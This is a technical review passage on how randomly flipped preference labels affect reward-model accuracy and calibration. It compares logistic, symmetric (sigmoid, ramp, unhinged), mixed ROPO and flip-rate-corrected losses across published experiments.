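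Shen and colleagues also trained on subsets of each dataset, which allows a rough check on whether lost information explains the damage from flipped labels. On SafeRLHF, models needed at least half of the data to reach 95% of their full accuracy, so keeping 85% to 94% after the flips is about what a large loss of data would produce. On HH-RLHF, a tenth to a quarter of the data was enough to reach 95%, yet models trained with flipped labels kept only 79% to 93%. This is a larger drop than the lost information would explain, perhaps because pairs with a clear winner lose more information than the calculation allows for. The networks may also have fitted some of the wrong labels.

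### Reward gaps after random flips

To see why accuracy held up, Shen and colleagues looked at the predicted probabilities on RewardBench, a benchmark that has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. As the flip rate rose, the predictions clustered around 0.5 for every dataset and model size. The predictions became less confident, but most did not switch to favoring the other response.

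Predictions collapsed towards 0.5 sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets, and the researchers suspect that HH-RLHF contained more errors to begin with. But the same paper shows that HH-RLHF has many pairs of very similar responses, which could also explain the early collapse. Preferences between similar responses are close to evenly split even when no labels are wrong, so the speed of the collapse isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

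Wu measured the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the test set and fitted an S-shaped curve to its decline. By this estimate, the gap halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula for the learned gap g̃ gives something to compare these figures with. Setting g̃ equal to half the original gap g and solving for the flip rate gives

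ε = σ(g/2) · σ(−g/2).

This is at most 25%, the limit for very narrow gaps, and is lower for wide gaps. DeBERTa's figure is within this range and matches an original gap of about 2.7. Gemma's figure is too high for a model that reaches the minimiser at every flip rate. After a single pass, Gemma may not have fully widened its gaps on the original labels, or its gaps on the flipped labels may have been wider than those labels justified. The estimate is also imprecise because Wu trained no models at flip rates between 30% and 50%.

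Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. Two networks that also differ in architecture are thin evidence for that.

As the gaps shrank, other factors had more influence on the reward. The correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. At 50% flips, the rewards still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A model whose predictions are all close to 0.5 can therefore still order responses systematically for a bad reason, such as their length.

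### Flips aimed at easy or hard pairs

Wu also reversed the labels of 30% of pairs chosen by reward gap instead of at random, either the "easy" pairs with the widest gaps or the "hard" pairs with the narrowest. Reversing the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, and DeBERTa then ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the original model. Reversing the easy pairs left the signal largely intact and changed the order of 23% of pairs, close to the 20% that random flips changed.

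This result is surprising because reversing easy pairs should do more harm than reversing close calls. Reversing every label turns a preference probability of η into 1 − η, so a pair at 0.55 moves only to 0.45, while a pair at 0.95 moves to 0.05. Wu argues that close calls supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but the logistic loss has its largest gradients on pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, such as reversed easy pairs. The experiment needs repeating before anyone uses it to decide which errors to fix first.

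### Choosing the best of 64 responses

To test whether flips also affect the choice of responses, Wu used the language model Gemma-3n-E4B to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of 1 to 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. With no flips, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

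For every reward model, including those trained with 50% of the labels flipped, the highest-scoring response scored higher as the number of responses grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It is bound to happen because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8, even if the numbers are random.

The scoring model was trained on HH-RLHF labels, so the test measures how far the choices drift from what that model scores highly, not how much worse people would find them.

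### Errors that annotators do not notice

The flips in these experiments simulate mistakes in recording people's choices. Wu also tested whether annotators would catch such a mistake. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. Immediately after each of four comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Their explanation drew on the swapped-in response in 42 of these cases, still described the original choice in 69, and was too vague to match with either in 71.

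The study suggests that asking annotators to review their choices would catch few recording errors, although the page made errors hard to spot by showing only one response, with no label to identify it. The 91% is not a flip rate, because participants had already chosen when the swap happened, and an ordinary project would have recorded their choices correctly.

Language models used as judges had a different weakness. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Some models detected the error only by rereading their own stated reasons. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, accepted 1.5% of false attributions when its first answer included reasons and 51.7% when it did not. Under explicit pressure to reconsider a correctly recorded choice, the median model reversed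 its choice 91.4% of the time.

Real datasets contain errors before anyone adds flips. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are wrong. This inference is shaky, because 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% if researchers and annotators erred independently and equally often, and a lower rate if some of the disagreement reflected real differences in taste.

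Because the data already contains labeling errors, "0% flips" doesn't mean clean labels. The total error rate after adding flips is also lower than the sum of the two rates, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 15% of labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels brings the total to 36%, not 45%.

### Why flips lowered the calibration error

Shen and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-chat on UltraFeedback and measured its calibration on RewardBench. Its expected calibration error was 0.183 without added flips and 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The error fell even though flips are supposed to make a model underconfident about clean labels, which would increase it.

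How Shen and colleagues measured calibration could be part of the answer. They enter each pair in both orders, so a probability of 0.8 for the chosen response counts as a prediction of 0.8 that came true and a prediction of 0.2 that did not. An earlier method enters each pair once, takes the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence, and checks whether that probability belongs to the chosen response. Shen and colleagues state that both methods give the same overall ECE, but theirs covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

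Suppose first that binning did not distort the ECE. The theory describes a model that is calibrated before any labels are flipped, and an ECE of 0.183 means this one was not. If it was overconfident, pulling its predictions towards 0.5 would bring them closer to the observed frequencies. For example, a model that gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.95 on every pair, and is right 76.5% of the time, has an ECE of 0.185. If flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the prediction by the usual formula, it becomes 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68. With the same accuracy, the ECE falls to 0.085. Both ECEs are close to the measured ones.

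In this example the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident, but the ECE does not show this change because it measures only the size of the error. A model whose prediction shrank only to 0.85 would have the same ECE of 0.085 and still be overconfident. The two published ECE values are consistent with either case.

They don't fit a model that was underconfident from the start. Shrinking its predictions would have increased the error unless its accuracy had fallen faster than its confidence, but accuracy on RewardBench was fairly stable up to 30% flipped labels.

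However, the bins could produce a similar fall without any improvement. The two ways of computing ECE agree only if there is a bin boundary at exactly 0.5. With 15 equal bins, the middle one runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. If a model gives every favourite a probability of 0.52, both of its predictions for each pair, 0.52 and 0.48, fall in that bin. Their average is 0.5 and half of them come true, so the ECE is zero. But if the model is right 76.5% of the time, it is badly underconfident, and ten bins would give an ECE of 0.245. Flips push predictions towards 0.5, where this can happen.

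Brier scores would help separate the explanations. In the first example, the score improves from 0.214 to 0.187 as the overconfidence goes away, but it would worsen to 0.240 if the predictions collapsed to 0.52. Shen and colleagues give no Brier scores. They plot observed frequencies against predicted probabilities at different flip rates, and conclude from the plot that calibration error falls with more noise and that predictions collapse to about 0.5 as the flip rate nears 50%. They do not discuss whether the model was overconfident to begin with.

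Evidence from other models makes initial overconfidence the more likely explanation. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 for eight epochs and examined its 433 errors on RewardBench. In these errors, the model scored the wrong response 3.83 points higher on average, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.98 that the wrong response was better. Some gaps were as large as 20. A calibrated model would be wrong on about two in a billion pairs with a gap that large, so even one such error on a benchmark of ordinary size is strong evidence of overconfidence.

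The researchers compared this model with one that learned from the strength of each preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The second model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50 and no gap above 2.5. The researchers interpret these small gaps as better calibration, but a model with smaller gaps on all pairs would also have smaller gaps on its errors.

It is less clear why a model like Llama2-7B-chat would start out overconfident. It may have widened its reward gaps too far, as networks trained on single labels tend to do. It could also have been well calibrated on UltraFeedback but less accurate on RewardBench, which has different prompts and labels. Testing the model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs with their original labels would separate these causes.

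So the lower ECE doesn't contradict the theory, and it doesn't make flipping labels a useful remedy. Dividing all the gaps by a constant greater than 1 would also reduce overconfidence, without changing how the responses are ranked.

### Calibration without added flips

Several papers from 2026 measured the calibration of reward models trained on the original labels. The closest comparison is *RewardUQ*, because its main calibration results also come from models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, with every pair in both orders. Its models, based on Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, had an ECE below 0.1, which is about as good as the result with 30% flips, but without added noise. The researchers chose training settings that kept ECE below 0.05 on UltraFeedback validation data. Even so, the smaller models were slightly overconfident in their most certain predictions.

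The figures in the table are not directly comparable because the studies define the correct answer differently and only some adjusted the predictions first.

| Source | Model | Correct answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Llama2-7B-chat, no added flips | RewardBench's chosen response | 0.183 |
| *RewardUQ* | Qwen3, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters | RewardBench's chosen response | below 0.1 |
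| WildReward study | WildReward | RM-Bench's chosen response | 0.028 after rescaling |
| WildReward study | ArmoRM | RM-Bench's chosen response | 0.088 after rescaling |
| Ordinal reward study | Qwen2.5-32B, before reward training | quality tier | 0.267 |
| Ordinal reward study | the same, trained on preferences | quality tier | 0.106 |
| Ordinal reward study | the same, trained on preferences and tiers | quality tier | 0.052 |

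The WildReward figures come from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a reward model on 186,000 user reactions to a chatbot's answers instead of on pairs of responses. They tested it on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, another benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. Before measuring ECE, they fitted two numbers on half of the test data to convert score differences into probabilities, and they did the same for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. This conversion removes any general overconfidence, so the results show how well score differences track accuracy after their scale is corrected. The differences did track accuracy, which rose to 87% when Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the widest differences.

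Thies and colleagues avoided such a correction in their test on RewardBench 2. They converted the four rewards for each prompt into probabilities of being the best response by raising e to the power of each reward and dividing by the sum of the four results. The response that the benchmark labels as best counts as correct. Calibration followed accuracy most closely for safety and for spotting off-topic answers. They suggest that quality in those categories varies by degrees, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong.

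All of these benchmarks use a single right answer for each comparison, so a model whose probabilities correctly match the split in people's preferences can look underconfident on them, as it can on majority labels.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured the calibration of quality grades rather than of preference probabilities. Its models give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared the predicted tier with one that GPT-4o and human reviewers had checked. The test favoured the best-calibrated model, whose training included tier labels, over the model with an ECE of 0.106, which had learned only from preferences. A low error on this test means that a model's confidence in its quality grades matches how often they are right, but the model could still misstate how often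 people prefer one good response to another.

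## Symmetric losses: sigmoid, ramp and unhinged

Label flips change the logistic loss's target from η to η̃. A symmetric loss, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K at every margin z, has the same target on flipped labels as on clean ones. But even when every label is correct, it pushes the model towards certainty about whichever response most people prefer, rather than towards η.

The symmetric losses that appear most often are the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses. In *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) credit Manwani and Sastry (2013) with the pioneering work on the robustness of symmetric losses to random label flips.

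| Loss | Formula | K | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^z) | 1 | approaches 0 as z grows |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | 1 | 0, at any margin of 1 or more |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | none, since it falls forever |

### Why flips leave the minimiser in place

Take any reward model and let L be its expected loss on clean labels. A flip reverses the sign of the margin, so a pair with clean margin z contributes ℓ(z) with probability 1 − ε and ℓ(−z) with probability ε. For a symmetric loss, ℓ(−z) is K − ℓ(z), and the expected loss on recorded labels is

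(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εK.

With the sigmoid loss and a flip rate of 0.2, the expected loss on recorded labels is 0.6L + 0.2, where L is the expected loss on clean labels. As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the model with the lower loss on clean labels also has the lower loss on recorded labels. Nishimori and colleagues state this result for any two reward functions, so it holds even for a network too small to fit every pair, and for any choice of pairs to compare. Their lemma extends it to unequal flip rates, provided the display order doesn't depend on content.

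The same calculation for the logistic loss gives (1 − 2ε)L plus ε times the average of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). The sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) rises from 1.39 at a gap of 0 to 5.01 at a gap of 5, so label flips add a penalty on wide gaps.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that every loss splits in exactly one way, up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. For the logistic loss on a pair of responses, the split is

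log(1 + e^−z) = −z/2 + ½ log(2 + e^z + e^−z).

Up to constants, the −z/2 term is the unhinged loss. The other term depends only on the size of the gap, not on the label. On clean labels, the two terms balance where the gap equals the log-odds of η. Flips multiply the unhinged term by 1 − 2ε and leave the other unchanged, so the balance moves to a narrower gap. Dropping the label-independent term would make the loss robust, but that term also stops the gap from growing without limit.

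### What a symmetric loss learns

Suppose again that the model can choose the gap g for one pair freely. The expected loss on clean labels is

ηℓ(g) + (1 − η)(K − ℓ(g)) = (2η − 1)ℓ(g) + (1 − η)K.

The probability η only scales ℓ(g) and shifts the total by a constant. The best gap is therefore the one with the smallest ℓ(g) whenever η is above one half, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99, and the negative of that gap whenever η is below one half. At exactly one half, every gap is equally good.

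For the sigmoid and unhinged losses, the best reward gap is infinite, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a probability of 1. For the ramp loss, all gaps of 1 or more are equally good, so the converted probability could be anything from 0.73 to 1.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that every classification-calibrated symmetric loss behaves this way. Its minimiser is a fixed number times the sign of η − ½, or infinite if the loss has no minimum, so η cannot be recovered from it. They warn against using these losses where the task depends on the model's confidence, such as a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low.

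In the running example, the model gives the favourite a probability p = σ(g), so the sigmoid loss is 1 − p when the favourite wins and p when it loses. With η = 0.9, the expected loss on clean labels is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p, or 0.9 − 0.8p. On labels with a flip rate of 0.2, it is 0.74 − 0.48p. Both expected losses decrease linearly in p, so they are lowest at p = 1. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 therefore has a clean loss of 0.18, which is higher than the 0.10 of a model that predicts certainty. The squared error on probabilities avoids this because its p² term puts the minimum at η.

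Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss is strictly proper (their Proposition 3.4), so η cannot be the only minimiser of a symmetric loss. Calibration is a weaker requirement, since a model can be calibrated without predicting η correctly for every pair, but they show that symmetric losses do not guarantee it either (Proposition 3.5).

The proof of Proposition 3.5 uses the fact that a symmetric loss has a minimiser that takes only two values, one for each side of one half. Such a model is calibrated if the upper value equals the average η of all pairs above one half and the lower value equals the average of those below. If every η moves closer to one half by the same factor, the minimiser stays the same because no pair changes sides, but the averages change, so the model is no longer calibrated. With the sigmoid loss the two values are 1 and 0, which are correct only if the winner of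 every pair is certain.

Real training stops before it reaches these limits. Suppose gradient descent widens a single gap g from zero in small steps. The expected gradient of the sigmoid loss has size (2η̃ − 1)σ(g)σ(−g), so the gap grows more slowly for pairs with η near 1/2 and for pairs with noisy labels. By the time a pair with η = 0.9 reaches a probability of 0.92 on clean labels, it has reached only 0.86 on labels with 20% flips, and a pair with η = 0.6 has reached 0.72 on clean labels. With more training, all three probabilities approach 1. A model trained briefly with the sigmoid loss could therefore look fairly well calibrated, but only because of when training stopped, and its probabilities at that point would still depend on the flip rate.

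### Overconfidence against underconfidence

Relative to clean labels, the sigmoid loss overstates the favourite's probability by 1 − η at any flip rate, while the logistic loss understates it by ε(2η − 1). The table compares the two losses at a flip rate of 0.2 for a model that can fit each pair freely.

| True η | Sigmoid prediction | Error | Logistic prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
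| 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| 0.86 | 1 | +0.14 | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | 0.74 | −0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1 | +0.01 | 0.79 | −0.20 |

The errors are equal in size where 1 − η = ε(2η − 1), which gives

η = (1 + ε) / (1 + 2ε).

The crossing point is about 0.86 at a flip rate of 0.2. Above it, as in the running example, the sigmoid loss gives a probability closer to the truth than the logistic loss does. The crossing point is 0.92 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 0.78 at 0.4. It never drops below 0.75, so for a pair on which fewer than three quarters of people agree, the logistic loss is closer at every flip rate below one half.

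A model that is certain about every pair in a dataset has an expected calibration error equal to its error rate. If half of the pairs have η = 0.9 and half have η = 0.6, this error is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the logistic loss at a flip rate of 0.2. The logistic loss would reach 0.25 on these pairs only if the flip rate rose to one half, where the labels carry no information.

Which loss does better can also depend on the score. For the pair at 0.9, the expected Brier score on clean labels is 0.100 for the sigmoid loss and 0.116 for the logistic loss, against a best possible 0.090. A logarithmic score would favor the logistic loss instead, because it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong prediction made with certainty.

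### Keeping the order when comparisons are uneven

The sigmoid loss has an advantage in ranking. If most people prefer the better response in every pair, and every pair has some chance of being compared, minimising the sigmoid loss gives the right order, however uneven the comparisons are. Multiplying the true rewards by a very large constant makes every gap large and keeps its sign correct, which brings the loss close to its lowest possible value on all pairs at once. A model that orders a compared pair wrongly cannot come as close, because that pair alone raises the loss above the lowest possible value by at least half of |2η̃ − 1|, multiplied by the pair's share of the data.

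The logistic loss has no such guarantee, because its target gaps are finite and flips stop them from adding up. In the earlier example with four responses, flips put B above A when annotators compared only three of the six pairs. Adding the other three pairs, each compared one hundredth as often, only reduces B's lead from 1.08 to about 0.96. With the same comparisons, the sigmoid loss favours the correct order.

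Nishimori and colleagues prove that any classification-calibrated loss preserves the order of responses if every pair has some chance of being compared and the majority always favours the better response. The logistic loss is classification-calibrated, but the theorem generally does not cover it when Bradley-Terry labels are flipped. The proof assumes that some set of rewards reaches the lowest loss available to a model that fits each pair freely. The sigmoid loss can get arbitrarily close to that level, but the logistic loss generally cannot with flipped labels.

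The guarantee for the sigmoid loss requires only that the majority of labels be correct for each pair, so it covers some distortions besides flips. In Xing's example of uneven attention, every majority is correct, so the sigmoid loss would rank all three responses correctly, unlike the logistic loss.

In practice, the advantage may be small. In the four-response example with rare extra comparisons, switching the ranking of A and B from confidently wrong to confidently right lowers the average sigmoid loss by about 0.0003. Sampling noise in a finite dataset could easily obscure a difference that small, and an optimiser could fail to find the better solution.

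The sigmoid loss also has a disadvantage when annotators never compare a pair. On clean labels, the logistic loss can order A and B without a direct comparison by adding up the reward gaps along the comparisons that link them. The sigmoid loss discards the size of each preference, so either order of A and B fits the three original comparisons equally well. Ordinary preference datasets leave most pairs of responses uncompared, so a reward model has to generalise from similar pairs, and the sigmoid loss gives it less information for doing so.

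### The unhinged loss and the effect of regularisation

The unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss for binary labels, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Symmetry makes ℓ(z) equal to K − ℓ(−z), so a convex ℓ must also be concave, and only a straight line is both. Lemire Paquin and colleagues attribute the binary result to van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) and prove a version for any number of classes.

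They also point out that the unhinged loss is robust for a different reason than the others. The sigmoid and ramp losses give less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model, which are more likely to be errors. The unhinged loss weights every pair equally, so training continues to widen the gaps of pairs the model already orders correctly, which offsets the effect of the errors.

Because the unhinged loss has no lower limit, something else must stop the rewards from growing. Suppose each response has its own reward, and training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards. Setting the derivative to zero gives

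rᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(2η̃ᵢⱼ − 1),

where wᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons between responses i and j. Each reward is proportional to a response's recorded wins minus its losses. Flips multiply all of these by 1 − 2ε and so never change their order. But the order can be wrong on clean labels, since an excellent response that rarely appears collects few wins.

Adding a squared penalty on the gap itself to the unhinged loss gives the familiar squared loss, up to scale and a constant: (1 − z)² = 2(1 − z) + z² − 1. Because this penalty discourages wide gaps, minimizing the squared loss recovers probabilities, but it recovers η̃ instead of η.

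Regularisation weakens the robustness of the other symmetric losses in the same way. With weight decay, which penalises large network weights, training on recorded labels minimises (1 − 2ε)L plus the penalty. This is equivalent to training on clean labels with the penalty divided by 1 − 2ε, so the minimiser stays exactly the same only without such a penalty. At a flip rate of 0.2, the effective penalty is 1.67 times as strong.

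Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose the barrier hinge loss as another way to contain the unhinged loss. It is convex, matches the unhinged loss up to a constant over a chosen range of margins, and rises steeply outside that range. For any η other than one half, the minimising gap is at one end of the range, so this loss cannot recover η either.

They tested the losses on data in which 65% of the examples labelled positive and 45% of those labelled negative were truly positive. On a dataset of spam emails, a small network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 84.1% with the unhinged loss, 82.3% with the barrier hinge, 80.9% with the sigmoid and 72.6% with the logistic. The savage loss, which caps the penalty for any one example but is not symmetric, reached 73.6%, so a cap alone is not enough. With convolutional networks on images, however, the unhinged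 loss often did badly, and the researchers suspect this is because it has no lower limit.

### Tests on preference data

Nishimori and colleagues call their method Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). Like DPO, it can train a language model directly on comparisons, but it uses a symmetric loss instead of the logistic loss.

They first trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits. Each image's digit is its true reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula determines how often each image wins. A digit that is larger by one wins 73% of the time. About 9% of the labels therefore favour the smaller digit before any are flipped. They trained convolutional networks for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs and averaged the test accuracy (in %) over five seeds.

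| Flip rate | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| 20% | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses perform clearly best at every flip rate. With the logistic loss, performance falls by 9 points at a flip rate of only 10%, far more than the shift in its minimiser would suggest. In Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF, which made a single pass through the data, it fell by 0.9 points at the same flip rate. The tasks differ a lot, but memorisation over 100 passes probably explains most of the 9-point drop. If so, the table mainly measures how well each loss limits memorisation of wrong labels, which the robustness proof does not address.

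For the language model test, Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 20,000 pairs from a binary version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
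|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the sigmoid loss leads the logistic loss by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that lead is present with no added flips. Errors already in the datasets could explain this, but so could the training settings, since every loss used the same learning rate and the same scale for the reward gap. The ten seeds in this test varied only the generated responses, so the standard deviations of 1 to 2 points don't include variation between training runs.

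The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes SymPO's performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods, which is a fair summary of these margins.

The 2025 experiments did not measure calibration. Ranking accuracy and win rates would look the same even if the model's probabilities were all close to 1. That may well have happened on the digits, since the networks could produce rewards from −20 to 20, and so gaps of up to 40.

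### A robust loss can still fit wrong labels

The identity (1 − 2ε)L + εK describes an average over all possible sets of label flips. A particular dataset contains only one such set, and a flexible enough network minimises its training loss by matching every recorded label, including the wrong ones, even when the loss is symmetric.

Olmin and Lindsten tested whether networks end up there. They reused the noisy digit images from their memorisation experiment but trained with the mean absolute error, which for two classes is twice the sigmoid loss. When training started from random weights, accuracy on clean test images stayed high, whereas it had declined with cross-entropy (the logistic loss extended to several classes).

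The researchers then repeated the training with the mean absolute error, but started from the weights of networks that had already trained for 500 passes with cross-entropy on the same labels. The retrained networks also fitted the wrong labels, and they reached a lower training loss than the networks that started from random weights. The networks with random starts must therefore have been stuck in local minima, which happened to keep them from fitting the wrong labels.

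The slope of the loss explains how this can happen. When a label contradicts the model by a margin of −5, the slope has a magnitude of 0.993 for the logistic loss but only 0.007 for the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss therefore gives a network that has learned the general pattern almost no push to memorise the exceptions. It is just as flat at large positive margins, so it also does very little to make a network forget exceptions it has already memorised.

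This protection depends on how training begins. A reward model trained to convergence with the logistic loss and then switched to the sigmoid loss might keep most of the errors it had memorised. The protection can also weaken when training starts from random weights. On one image task, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that ranking performance with the sigmoid loss declined over training, though more slowly than with most non-symmetric losses.

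The flat slope also slows learning from correct labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that models trained with mean absolute error tend to underfit, and that cross-entropy often does better on clean data.

### Mixing the sigmoid and logistic losses

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) add the sigmoid and logistic losses to try to get the benefits of both. They give the sigmoid loss α times the weight of the logistic loss, with α = 14 in their main experiments. They prove that the sigmoid loss alone would give every preference a probability of 0 or 1. They keep some of the logistic loss partly for its "softer" probabilities, which they suggest could help language models avoid discriminating against minorities.

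How soft the probabilities become follows from the expected loss on one freely fitted pair. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the predicted probability p satisfies

η̃ − ½ = (p − ½) / (1 + 2αp(1 − p)).

With α = 0 this is the logistic loss, and p equals η̃. For any finite α, the right-hand side increases with p, so each value of η̃ corresponds to a different prediction p. Even with a small logistic share, we can therefore recover the noisy probability from p, but only by using this formula rather than reading p as the probability.

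The logistic part also makes the loss sensitive to flips again. With equal weights (α = 1), the recorded probability of 0.74 in the running example gives a prediction of 0.81, whereas the prediction on clean labels would be 0.94. The next table extends this comparison to other losses and to a closer contest, with a flip rate of 0.2.

| Loss | η = 0.9, clean | η = 0.9, flipped | η = 0.6, clean | η = 0.6, flipped |
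|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Equal mixture | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| ROPO mixture (α = 14) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Putting more weight on the sigmoid part makes the prediction less sensitive to flips but more overconfident. For a given pair and flip rate, some value of α would make these two errors cancel, but they would not cancel for other pairs. The equal mixture's prediction is 0.09 too low for the pair at 0.9 and only 0.01 too low for the pair at 0.6. With α = 14, the predictions are much too high for the pair at 0.6, so the mixture provides little of the softening that Liang and colleagues wanted.

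The formula also becomes more sensitive to prediction errors as α grows. At α = 14, recorded probabilities from 0.74 to 0.90 all correspond to predictions between 0.965 and 0.992, so an error of 0.01 in the prediction becomes an error of about 0.06 in η̃. Even a perfect conversion gives only η̃, and recovering η from it requires the flip rate.

The mixture seems to help language models trained on noisy labels. Liang and colleagues compared versions of their method using Mistral-7B and the UltraFeedback dataset, and had GPT-4 judge the responses against those of an older model.

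| Training method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Mixed loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Mixed loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Mixed loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

On its own, the mixed loss lowers win rate by 1.4 points without added flips and raises it by 3.7 points with 40% added flips. In this table, the filtering step adds only 1.7 points at 40%, less than half the loss's contribution, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method.

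Nishimori and colleagues also tested the mixed loss without the other steps. At 40% flips, it had a win rate of 81.2% on HH-RLHF and 58.4% on UltraFeedback, slightly below the sigmoid loss on both and above the logistic loss. Without flips, it did about as well as the sigmoid loss. This would be expected if the logistic component makes the mixed loss more sensitive to noise, but the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. In the published version of *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the full method beats every alternative they tried, under both random flips and four more realistic kinds of noise. None of these comparisons measured calibration.

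The filtering step can distort probabilities further. Partway through training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. In the running example, 26 of every 100 recorded labels go against the majority. Of these, 18 are flips and 8 are correct records of people who preferred the other response. A filter based on the loss cannot tell them apart, because the same pair with the same label has the same loss. If it removed all 26, the remaining 74 labels would be unanimous, and a model trained on them would learn a probability of 1 even with a strictly proper loss.

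## Losses that assume a flip rate: two corrections and label smoothing

Olmin and Lindsten's proof that no robust loss is strictly proper does not cover losses that take the flip rate ε as an input. If ε is known, the noise formula can be inverted to give η = (η̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so the recorded labels are enough to recover the clean preference probability η.

Researchers train on preference data with three losses that assume a flip rate ε. If ε is correct, minimising the expected loss recovers the clean preference probability η under both forward correction and the unbiased loss. Label smoothing uses the same ε, but its minimiser is further from η than that of the ordinary logistic loss. The ranking can change for a network that memorises its labels, where label smoothing can be the best of the three and the unbiased loss the worst.

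### Forward correction

The ordinary logistic loss treats σ(z) as the probability of the recorded label. Forward correction first passes σ(z) through the noise formula, and then takes the logarithm:

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

A freely fitted model minimises this loss when applying the noise formula to its prediction p gives the recorded frequency. In the running example, this means 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.74, so p = 0.9 and the reward gap is 2.20, the same as on clean labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) proves this result for any number of classes and for unequal flip rates, provided the network is expressive enough.

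Reward modelling has used this correction since at least 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long, and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of all random answers are wrong, so the flip rate is 0.05 and the probability of the recorded choice becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(z).

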